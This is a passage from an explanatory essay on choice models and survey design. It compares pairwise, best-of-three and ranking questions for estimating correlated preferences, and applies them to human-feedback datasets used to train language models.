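We might expect small context effects when people judge dishes, films or pieces of writing, which they don't usually compare as columns of numbers, and larger ones for products described by price and specification. However, Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) point out that researchers have studied the attraction effect only where people are nearly indifferent between the main options, and they quote an argument by Huber and others that clear preferences would weaken it. Pairwise answers reveal least about correlation when options are nearly tied, so researchers depend most on triples in the cases where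 a context effect could distort them most.

### A rival model for the same answers

The same data can support a model in which context does all the work. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, start from the logit and let every option change the value of every other option shown beside it:

The probability that a respondent chooses x from a set of options C is e^(sum of u_xz over the other options z in C), divided by the sum of the same expression over every option in C.

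The number u_xz is the effect of z's presence on the value of x. Effects from several options add up. The model describes a single chooser, so it includes no differences in taste.

It can nevertheless reproduce the bus example exactly. In the version with a correlation of 0.8, all pairs split evenly and the car gets 42.8% of the best-of-three choices. Suppose instead that each bus lowers the other's value by 0.40, and that the car and the buses have no effect on each other. The two buses still split evenly when only they are on offer, because both values fall by the same amount. When the car is also available, each bus has a weight of e^(−0.40), or about 0.67, against the car's 1, so the car gets about 43%. The same choices could therefore arise because people who like one bus tend to like the other, or because everyone has the same tastes and each bus makes the other look worse.

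Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of a single size never identify their model. Choices from all sets of two different sizes do, as long as at least one of the sizes is neither 2 nor the full number of options. Pairs and triples are therefore enough once there are four or more options. With exactly three options their theorem doesn't apply, but the equations still have a unique solution. So the context-dependent model and the correlated probit need the same kind of data:

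| Options | Free numbers from pairs and triples | Unknowns, correlated probit | Unknowns, context-dependent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| 10 | 285 | 53 | 89 |

With three options, the context-dependent model has as many unknowns as observed numbers. It can fit any pairwise and best-of-three probabilities between 0 and 1, including those that violate regularity, so a perfect fit is no evidence for it. With four or more options, either model can fail to fit the data, and a researcher can compare how well the two predict new choices.

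Seshadri and colleagues did this with surveys of how people around San Francisco travelled to work (5,029 choices) and to a shopping centre (3,157 choices). They rejected IIA with a p-value of 10^(−7), and their model predicted held-out choices better than a logit or mixtures of several logits. Correlated tastes could equally explain the rejection of IIA. The comparison with mixtures is more informative, because mixtures of logits are random utility models. But Ragain and Ugander cite a theorem by McFadden and Train that such mixtures can approximate any random utility model, so a different mixture might have predicted better. Travellers also chose from the options they actually had, and people who could choose a car may differ from people who could not.

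Linking each commuter's answers can separate the two explanations. If tastes last, 42.8% of commuters choose the car over one bus on one day and over the other bus on another day, as before. If all commuters share the same values and each choice has independent noise, only 25% do.

### Overlooked options

Random utility also assumes that people choose the best of all the options on the screen, but they may not look at every option, particularly when looking takes effort. *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of *Random Utility and Limited Consideration*, tested this with 2,135 online participants who made 12,297 choices. The experiment covered every possible set of options, included a default that was worse than the alternatives, and varied how much effort it took to understand the options.

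When the researchers pooled all the choices, they were inconsistent with random utility. When analysed separately by level of effort, the choices were consistent with it at low and high effort but not at intermediate effort, the only condition with an attraction effect. Both the pooled and the separate choices fitted a model in which people choose the best of the options they happen to consider. Under that model, Aguiar and colleagues estimate that 24% of people made a worse choice than they could have when the effort was high, 17% when it was intermediate and 4% when it was low.

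The high-effort choices passed the test of random utility, but the distribution of preferences behind them differed from the one behind the low-effort choices. Random assignment of sets and payment should have kept real preferences the same. Passing the test therefore doesn't guarantee that the recovered preferences are the ones people would show if they considered everything.

Comparing three options takes more effort than comparing two, so the same distortion could arise between triples and pairs. Suppose commuters consider both options in every pair, but a fifth of them overlook one of the three in a triple. If they overlook each option equally often, the car's share in the bus example falls from 42.8% to 40.9%, and the researcher estimates a correlation of 0.68 instead of 0.8. If they always overlook the car because it appears last on the screen, its share falls to 34.3% and the estimated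 correlation to 0.10.

Some people respond to a larger set of options by not choosing at all. This choice overload violates regularity if "none of these" counts as an option, because its share rises when other options are added. Aguiar and colleagues found no statistical support for choice overload. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022) argue in *A Better Test of Choice Overload* that the usual tests are too weak to detect it. They found strong evidence of overload in a new experiment, using more powerful tests based on random utility. Studies that let people abstain should therefore not assume that the abstention rate means the same thing for pairs and triples.

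### Are lower ranks as careful as the first?

A researcher who asks for a full ranking of each triple doesn't need separate pairwise questions, but has to trust respondents' second choices as much as their first. Chapman and Staelin (1982), in *Exploiting Rank Ordered Choice Set Data within the Stochastic Utility Model*, treated a ranking as a sequence of choices, first from the whole list and then from the remaining items, which yields several choices from each respondent. They recognised that the later choices might be less reliable and proposed checking how many to use.

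Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and Testing Econometric Models for Rank-Ordered Data*, allowed the amount of noise to change with position in the ranking. If people only become more careless at lower positions, all the effects in the model shrink by the same factor there, and the researcher can correct for it. Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi (1992), in *Analysis of the Reliability of Preference Ranking Data*, found that estimates differed significantly between positions, which casts doubt on pooling data across positions without adjustment.

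A ranking of three requires only one choice after the first, so fatigue is less of a problem than with a list of ten. But that second choice supplies the information a best-of-three answer lacks. In the bus example with a correlation of 0.8, about 75% of the people who put the blue bus first put the red one second. If 30% of respondents toss a coin for second place, more people will put the car between the buses. A researcher who assumes that each pair splits evenly and uses the frequency of that ranking will estimate a correlation of 0.67 instead of 0.8.

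Checking the rankings against direct comparisons is a simple way to detect this. In the same example, the careless rankings imply that the red bus beats the car 47.9% of the time, while a direct comparison gives 50%. A large enough sample of direct comparisons would reveal the gap, although a context effect could also cause one.

### Truthful answers and the number of options

People may also have a reason to name something other than their favourite. In *Incentive and Informational Properties of Preference Questions* (2007), Carson and Groves analysed surveys that inform public decisions, such as whether to pay for a new nature reserve. When a survey asks people to choose between the present situation and one proposal, a yes can only make the proposal more likely, so people do best to say yes if they want it at the stated cost and no otherwise. Economists call such a question incentive compatible.

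For the results to hold, respondents must care about the outcome and believe that their answers might affect it. The authority must be able to collect the payment if the proposal goes ahead. Otherwise people can say yes to make the proposal available and decide later whether to pay. Each answer must also not influence other decisions, which is hard to ensure when a survey asks a series of questions.

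With three options, the argument fails even if all these conditions hold. Suppose a town will fund whichever of a car park, a blue bus line and a red bus line gets the most votes. Supporters of the red line who expect it to come last have a reason to vote for the blue line, to stop the car park. If a third of the red line's supporters do so, its share falls from 28.6% to 19.1% and the blue line's rises from 28.6% to 38.1%, while the car park's stays at 42.8%. A researcher who assumed honest answers and even pairs would conclude that the variance of opinions about the gap between the car park and the blue line is nearly twice the variance for the car park and the red line, when the two are actually equal.

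Strategic answering is a problem when many people's answers are combined into one decision, but not when each answer affects only the person who gives it. Participants in McCausland and colleagues' study each played one lottery that they had chosen themselves, so their best policy was to name their favourite, whatever the size of the set. Raters with no stake in the result have no reason to answer strategically, but no strong reason to think hard either. Raters who know that their answers will shape a product they use are more like voters, who can gain by answering strategically.

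Carson and Groves's argument supports using two-option questions for public decisions, but three-option questions can give more information per answer. Rolfe and Bennett (2009) compared the formats in *The Impact of Offering Two Versus Three Alternatives in Choice Modelling Experiments* and reported more robust statistical models from the three-option version. This supports using three options in practice, but it doesn't establish that people apply the same values in both formats, which would require the two versions to give matching estimates. Comparing how often people keep the present situation can't establish this either, because under random utility some people who reject the first proposal can choose a second one, even if their values are the same in both formats.

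### Different people for different questions

Subtracting best-of-three shares from pairwise shares makes sense only if both describe the same population. Suppose a researcher asks the whole town the pairwise questions but asks the best-of-three questions at a shopping centre with a large car park. If the people there are slightly fonder of driving, the car's best-of-three share might be three points too high. That would create the same false correlation of 0.31 as a three-point context effect, even though everyone answered honestly and consistently.

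Assigning questions to people at random removes this problem in an experiment. In data on ordinary behaviour, the options people face are rarely assigned at random. Aguiar and colleagues note that the limits on what people can choose may be related to what they like, as with commuters who own no car because they prefer the bus.

Even when one person answers all the questions, their tastes or attention may change along the way. McCausland and colleagues tested for this using the order of each person's six choices within each pair. Twelve of the 141 participants had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about seven. In all ten pairs, one participant chose one lottery until some point and the other from then on, as though they had switched to a new rule partway through. If the pairs had come first and the triples second, such a switch would have looked like a context effect.

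### Rankings that almost never occur

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that a number of answers proportional to γ^(−24) is enough to guarantee a good estimate, where γ is the minimum probability they assume for any three-way ranking. Halving γ multiplies that number by about 17 million. The real requirement may be far smaller, because this is only an upper limit and the paper's lower limit doesn't depend on γ. Still, a smaller γ does require more answers, because rare rankings carry information that a small sample will miss.

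Models A and B have the same win rate for every pair, but 1.6% of people in A and 0.7% in B give the ranking 3, 2, 1. If 5% of people in B rank the options at random, B's figure rises to about 1.5%, close to A's, while the pairwise win rate between neighbouring options falls only from 76.0% to 74.7%. A few careless respondents can therefore hide most of the visible difference between two quite different sets of correlations. When one option is much more popular than another, measuring the rare rankings depends even more on having careful respondents than on having many.

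### Checks that can reject the assumptions

Pairwise choices alone are enough to detect some violations. Under random utility, the probabilities that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a must add up to between 1 and 2, because every ranking contains one or two of these preferences. In a symmetrical cycle, each option can therefore beat the next at most two-thirds of the time. Ragain and Ugander describe a model based on rock-paper-scissors that can exceed this limit. Each option beats the next with the same probability α, and each gets a third of the choices when all three are available. If α is above 2/3, the less popular option in a pair is chosen more often when the third is added, which violates regularity.

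Testing regularity requires choices from both pairs and triples. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2020) notes that regularity is the first group of the Block-Marschak inequalities. With three options, it is the only group that needs testing, since the six differences between pairwise and best-of-three probabilities are the probabilities of the six rankings. With four or more options, the remaining inequalities add further conditions. McCausland and colleagues found that their data on five lotteries barely distinguished regularity from the full set of inequalities, so a researcher with a limited budget loses little by testing regularity first. For studies that ask for the best and the worst option, *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* proves that a corresponding set of inequalities is also necessary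 and sufficient for the choices to fit a random utility model.

Sampling error can make an estimated probability slightly negative even when random utility holds, so these checks need a statistical test. Kitamura and Stoye's 2018 test is often too slow to run. Turansick (2023) attributes much of the slowness to describing the set of permitted choice probabilities by its corners, each of which corresponds to a ranking of the options. Turansick proposes an equivalent test that uses the set's faces, which correspond to the Block-Marschak inequalities. Ten options have more than 3.6 million rankings but only 5,120 of these inequalities.

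Respondents' choices must pass a stricter test to fit the correlated probit than to fit random utility in general. With three options, the probit's one spare restriction is that the gaps between mean utilities must add up. Given the pairwise probabilities of models A and B, a best-of-three share of 20% for option 2 would rule out the probit but not random utility in general, and a share of 26% would rule out both.

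Testing this restriction misses some large errors. In the logit example with shares of 60%, 30% and 10% for coffee, tea and milk, the probabilities satisfy the probit's restriction to within half a percent. But a probit fitted to them would give the gap between coffee and tea a variance about 40% smaller than that of the gap between tea and milk, although the two variances are equal in the logit.

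The restriction rules out nothing when all pairs split evenly, because all three mean gaps are then zero and some probit exactly fits any best-of-three shares below 50%. So no check on three options alone would detect the three-point context effect that produced a correlation of 0.31. A fourth option can help, because triangles that share a side must give it the same length. If the effect occurs only when options 1, 2 and 3 appear together, that triple implies that s_23 is about 17% shorter than s_12, while the triples that contain option 4 imply that the two are equal. But if option 1 gains three points in every triple that includes it, the triangles fit together, and no number of anonymous pairwise and best-of-three answers about these four options will reveal the mistake.

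## Designing a rating protocol

Each additional kind of question relies on another assumption about respondents, so a protocol should include only the kinds its purpose requires, which are often just pairwise comparisons.

### What the answers are for

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reduces the question of which of two chatbots people prefer to one number, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluator prefers the second system, so a developer doesn't need to estimate correlations. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 800 comparisons if one system wins 55% of the time and about 4,900 if it wins 52%. The paper discards ties, which makes each remaining judgment more informative about the direction of preference. That is sensible here, but a researcher who wants to know why people disagree should keep the ties.

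Pairwise comparisons are also enough to rank many options. Under the correlated probit, they identify the order of the means. Total wins give an order without any model, provided every pair appears equally often. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) considers the related task of finding the top few items on a small budget by combining pairwise comparisons with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. As the sushi menus showed, the best few items are not always the best set to offer together, because two similar favourites please the same people.

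Pairs can be enough to personalise for someone when they all come from that person. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes UserAlign, a method that searches a pool of 20 texts or 40 images for one that suits a particular user. It keeps a current favourite and repeatedly asks the user to compare it with a challenger. With no other information, finding the best of 20 takes at least 19 comparisons, because each of the others has to lose once. Knowing how tastes are correlated across the population could shorten the search, but this has to be learned from other people's answers, and anonymous pairs are usually not enough.

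| Aim | Questions to ask |
|---|---|
| Choose between two systems | Pairs |
| Put many options in order | Pairs, each equally often |
| Find one person's favourite | Pairs, all answered by that person |
| Predict a new person's choices from a few answers | Three-way rankings or linked answers from many people, then a few answers from the new person |
| Choose a set that serves many people | Three-way rankings, or best-of-three choices together with pairs |
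| Learn why raters disagree | The same question repeated to the same person, and an option to abstain |

A developer who can release only one model may want a compromise that no group finds very bad. Chidambaram and colleagues propose an algorithm to find one, starting from the types of rater that EM-DPO identifies. A type's regret is the reward it loses compared with a model trained for that type alone, and the algorithm looks for the model that minimizes the largest regret across types. The algorithm needs each type's preferences separately, and a developer who has collected only anonymous pairs may not be able to estimate them reliably.

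### Information and effort

In the bus example, suppose all three options have the same mean and variance, and the values of the two buses are in fact uncorrelated. Suppose also that the researcher knows the car's value is independent of both. How many answers does the researcher need to estimate the correlation between the buses' values?

A change of 0.1 in the correlation moves the car's best-of-three share by only about 0.9 percentage points. Estimating the correlation with a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 2,600 best-of-three answers, if the researcher already knows that every pair splits evenly. If the pairwise rates must be estimated too, the total rises to about 11,200 answers, roughly half of them to pairwise questions, because the estimate then depends on the difference between two percentages that both contain error.

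About 660 three-way rankings would give the same precision. The useful statistic is the share of rankings that place the car second, which changes twice as fast with the correlation as the share that place it first. It also hardly depends on the means when they are nearly equal, because making the car slightly more popular gives it more first places and fewer last places but about the same number of second places.

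Strong correlations are easier to measure. At a true correlation of 0.8, the number of answers needed falls from 2,600 to about 730 for best-of-three questions and from 660 to about 90 for rankings.

This assumes that respondents choose their second place as carefully as their first. If they do, a three-way ranking is worth the extra time, even if it takes several times as long as a best-of-three choice.

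Other formats reveal different numbers of pairwise preferences per answer:

| Format | Options to read | Pairwise preferences revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | 2 | 1 |
| Best of three | 3 | 2 |
| Ranking of three | 3 | 3 |
| Best of four | 4 | 3 |
| Best and worst of four | 4 | 5 |
| Ranking of four | 4 | 6 |
| Ranking of nine | 9 | 36 |

Naming the best and worst of three options gives the full ranking, and with four options it leaves out only the order of the middle two. Best-worst answers would distinguish Fishburn's two populations, because the people who rank option a first rank d last in the matched population and c last in the crossed one.

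However, best-worst answers don't settle every such case. Suppose one population is split equally among the 12 rankings that can be reached from abcd by an even number of swaps, and a second is split equally among the other 12. Both populations give the same best-worst answers in the same proportions for every set of options. Yet among people who prefer a to b, two thirds also prefer c to d in the first population and only one third do in the second. If the distribution of values is unknown and the study aims to learn how two separate preferences are related, respondents should rank all four options or answer both pairwise questions.

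The effort these answers take depends on the material. Constantinos Daskalakis, a co-author of *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, told MIT News that comparing two things is cognitively much easier than giving one of them a precise score. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* similarly favors pairs over picking the best of a large pool, which becomes impractical as the pool grows. Neither argument counts strongly against three options. If most of the work is reading, adding a third response of the same length to a pair increases the time by half, and a ranking then reveals three pairwise preferences instead of one. With long answers, though, respondents may forget the first by the time they finish the third. The best way to measure these effects is to run a pilot that times each format on the real material and repeats some questions to check consistency.

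Simple ratings can be even cheaper, according to *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*. They also show whether any of the options is good enough, which comparisons can't. If the same people rate several items, the ratings can reveal correlations too. But lenient raters approve of nearly everything and strict raters of very little, which makes all the items look positively correlated even when the underlying preferences are not. Comparisons avoid this problem because each respondent's leniency cancels out.

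### How the number of answers grows

The figure of 660 is for one triple in an especially simple case. For a list of n options, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that N three-way rankings are enough to estimate every entry of μ and Σ to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N ≥ C n² ε^(−2) γ^(−24) log(n/δ) log⁶(n/(γε)).

Here C is a constant that the paper doesn't specify, and γ is again the minimum probability of any three-way ranking. The researcher chooses which triples to ask about. Ignoring logarithmic factors, doubling the number of options quadruples the number of rankings required, and so does halving the permitted error. This is encouraging, because the number of entries in Σ also grows with the square of n.

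The factor γ^(−24) makes the formula useless for deciding how many answers to collect. Three options have six orders, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least about 5 × 10^18. The exponent is so large because the proof multiplies the worst cases of successive steps. An error in the ranking frequencies can grow by a factor of about γ^(−4) when they are turned into angles, by another γ^(−6) when the angles are turned into the shape of a triangle, and by another γ^(−2) when the triangles are put together. The total is γ^(−12), which becomes γ^(−24) because the number of answers rises with the square of the precision required.

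The rarer a ranking is, the more answers a researcher needs to estimate its frequency. Estimating it to within about 10% of its true value requires seeing the ranking roughly 100 times. In model A, 1.6% of people rank the options 3, 2, 1, so measuring that ranking this precisely takes about 6,200 answers. A ranking held by one person in 10,000 takes about a million.

A protocol can reduce the number of answers it needs by using triples for options that are close in popularity and pairs for the rest. Deriving difference variances from pairwise win rates and known mean gaps works well where triples work badly. Estimating s_ij to within 10% this way takes about 230 comparisons when one option wins 84% of the time, but about 15,800 when it wins 54%. The saving depends on the assumption of a normal distribution, especially when one option wins nearly always.

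Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an accurate Σ if some pair of options appears together in fewer than log(1/δ)/(4ε²) three-way questions. The proof compares two populations with equal means. In one, all the options are uncorrelated before normalisation, and in the other, a single pair has a correlation of ε. Any question that leaves out either member of that pair gets the same answers in both populations, so only questions that include both can tell the populations apart.

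With ε and δ both at 0.05, the theorem implies that if any pair appears in 300 questions or fewer, the estimate can be off by 0.0125 or more at least 5% of the time. This bound can't be used to set a budget either, because 300 questions are far too few. By the same calculation that gave 660 rankings, keeping the error below 0.0125 with 95% probability would take about 160,000 rankings containing that pair. The paper calls its method near-optimal because the two bounds grow in the same way with n, ε and δ, up to logarithms, though they don't match in γ. A survey designer can still conclude from the lower bound that every pair has to appear in some triple when the means are equal.

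### Which triples to ask

Twenty options form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. The triples chosen for rating must cover every pair, and shared pairs must link them all, directly or through a chain of other triples.

A simple solution is to pick one option as an anchor and ask about all 171 triples that contain it. The scale then passes from any pair of options to any other through at most three triples, which limits how much error accumulates along the way. The 171 triples also supply 153 more equations than are needed to determine the difference variances, and the researcher can use the extra equations to check the model. At 660 rankings per triple, the survey would take about 113,000 rankings.

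Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use a more elaborate design. For each option, they arrange the others in a branching tree and ask about that option together with each pair of neighbours in the tree. This takes fewer than n² triples (at most 360 for 20 options), and the length of the chains grows only logarithmically with n. The anchor design needs about half as many triples, and its chains don't get longer as n grows.

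An anchor's disadvantage is that it appears in every question. If it is far more popular than the other options, hardly anyone will rank it last, and every triangle will depend on rare answers. If it changes how people see the options beside it, the error will affect all of Σ. A moderately popular anchor reduces the first risk, and a few triples without the anchor help detect the second.

Designs in which every pair appears in exactly one triple look more efficient and are a trap. Seven options, for example, need only these seven triples to cover all 21 pairs:

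123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347, 356.

No two of the seven triangles share a pair of items. If the means are equal, the researcher learns each triangle's shape but not the triangles' relative sizes, which leaves six numbers unknown however many people answer. If the means differ, the researcher can use the gaps between them to compare the sizes, but this becomes unreliable as the means get closer.

Three extra triples are enough to repair the design. Each shares one pair with each of three original triples, so it can join three separate pieces into one. Ten triples in total is the minimum for seven options, because the first triple covers three of the 21 pairs and each later triple that connects to the rest adds at most two. For 20 options, the same argument gives a minimum of 95 triples.

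### When the items are prompts with responses

In feedback on language models, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues treat each combination of a prompt and a response as an item. A modest dataset of 1,000 prompts with four responses each has 4,000 items and about 8 million difference variances. Only 6,000 of these concern two responses to the same prompt. Raters are never asked to compare responses to different prompts, such as a recipe and tax advice, so anonymous answers alone can't identify how the items in those pairs are correlated.

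A developer needs those correlations for personalisation, because they show whether someone who liked a short recipe will also want a short answer about tax.

Shared features keep the number of unknowns manageable. If each response has k measured features and people's weights on them are jointly normal, the model has k + k(k+1)/2 − 1 unknowns however many prompts there are, or 64 for ten features. Another option is a low-rank covariance plus item-specific variance, in which a few hidden traits account for most of the correlations and each item also has its own variance. With 100 items and three traits, this replaces 4,950 difference variances with about 400 numbers. The theorem on three-way answers doesn't cover a Σ of rank below n − 1, so the item-specific variance is needed for the theorem to apply. Without features, each item's traits still have to be estimated from answers about that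 item, so a low-rank model can't predict preferences for a response nobody has rated.

Replacing item labels with features can make a model less accurate if the features leave out something people care about. In Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' tests on MovieLens films with over 1,000 ratings, replacing each film's label with a language model's description lowered the logit's accuracy from 62% to 57% and the best-of-three probit's from 61% to 57%. Among films with over 50,000 ratings, using descriptions made no difference.

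### Rankings of language-model responses

OpenAI already asked raters to compare more than two options in 2022, when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using people's rankings of four to nine responses to each prompt. The training procedure split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of nine responses produced 36 pairs.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares this procedure with one that uses each ranking whole. Under its assumptions that rewards are linear in known features and rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, both methods converge to the right rewards, but using whole rankings is slightly more precise. If people rank a fixed set of equally good responses, splitting requires about 6% more rankings for the same precision when there are four responses and 14% more when there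 are nine. Treating the 36 pairs from each ranking of nine responses as independent also makes the standard errors too small, by a factor of about 1.8.

However, the Plackett-Luce model has no correlations for splitting to remove. When tastes are correlated, splitting rankings into anonymous pairs loses much more information. In the bus example, splitting leaves only three pairwise rates, all 50%, so a developer could collect millions of rankings and still learn nothing about the correlation.

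Splitting a best-of choice into pairs is worse, because it can distort even the pairwise rates. The usual method pairs the winner with each loser. With a correlation of 0.8 between the buses, the car is the best of three 42.8% of the time and each bus 28.6%. When the red bus wins, the method produces no comparison between the car and the blue bus. The car wins 60% of the remaining comparisons between them, but would win only 50% if they were compared directly. The method gives the right rates if IIA holds, so it looks harmless to anyone using a logit, which assumes IIA.

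A logit fitted directly to the best-of-three answers makes the same mistake and scores the car higher than either bus. A language model trained on such scores would learn to favour responses that differ from the others on offer, even if people don't prefer them on average. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues more generally that human preferences between texts violate IIA, so training methods that assume it can reward responses people don't prefer, and that this hinders the use of new question formats. Moving from pairs to triples without changing the model may therefore make the results worse.

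*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used this conversion to check, in English-language data, whether people choose the more agreeable response. It turned 3,144 choices among four responses into 9,432 pairwise comparisons. The chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 16.5% of the comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%. The study also reported that the chosen response was the single most agreeable of the original four only 4.8% of the time. Reporting both results is good practice. The pairs here only describe which responses people chose, so someone estimating values from the same data should use the original choices.

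Those choices come from Community Alignment, a dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). It is better suited than most datasets to studying correlated tastes. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, which gives 325 pairs of conversations by the same person to compare. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. Ten choices are too few to analyze each prompt separately, since a share near 25% would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. An analysis therefore has to pool the answers through features, repeated annotators, or both.

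A language model's responses to a prompt are often so similar that choosing between them reveals little about the chooser, and no question format can solve this problem. For this dataset, the researchers therefore used negatively correlated sampling to obtain more varied responses. Zhu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to want this variety. Their guarantee covers rewards only along the features in which the compared responses differed. They also construct cases where a system trained to maximise the fitted reward does badly however many comparisons the developer collects, because it can favour responses that the data hardly cover.

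*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to a pseudonymous identifier and a detailed profile of the participant. It has 1,500 participants, with a median of six conversations each. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants began each conversation by rating responses from up to four language models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The models had instructions to stay under 50 words, partly to reduce fatigue. These opening ratings can be converted into rankings, which contain joint information within a question, and the identifiers link each participant's rankings across questions.

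In each later turn, participants rated two more responses, both from the model they had rated highest at the start, so what they saw depended on what they liked. The opening turns are therefore a safer basis for estimating correlations across the population.

### Choosing respondents and keeping records

Stanford's *Whose Preferences?*, a chapter of course material on learning from human preferences, warns against asking more questions of the people who answer most readily. In its example of an assistant for scientific reviewers, this favours senior people with spare time. The assistant becomes more useful to them, so they use it more and supply even more of the data. Oversampling prolific raters would also bias estimated correlations towards their tastes. The chapter recommends setting a minimum number of questions for each group and choosing the most informative questions within groups.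 To compare pairs with triples, the researcher should also assign the two formats at random within each group.

Many of the problems above arise after collection, when somebody converts or pools the answers and discards what tied them together. A protocol can prevent this by recording:

- every option shown, including the rejected ones, and its position on the screen;
- the answer in its original form, with ties and abstentions, before any conversion into pairs;
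- an identifier for the question, so that pairs taken from one ranking stay together;
- a pseudonymous identifier for the respondent, with the time of each answer and how long it took;
- how the researcher chose the question and its options for that respondent, and with what probability if the choice was random;
- the exact instructions and payment, and what respondents were told about the use of their answers;
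- the respondent's group, where it matters, with results aggregated before anyone shares them.
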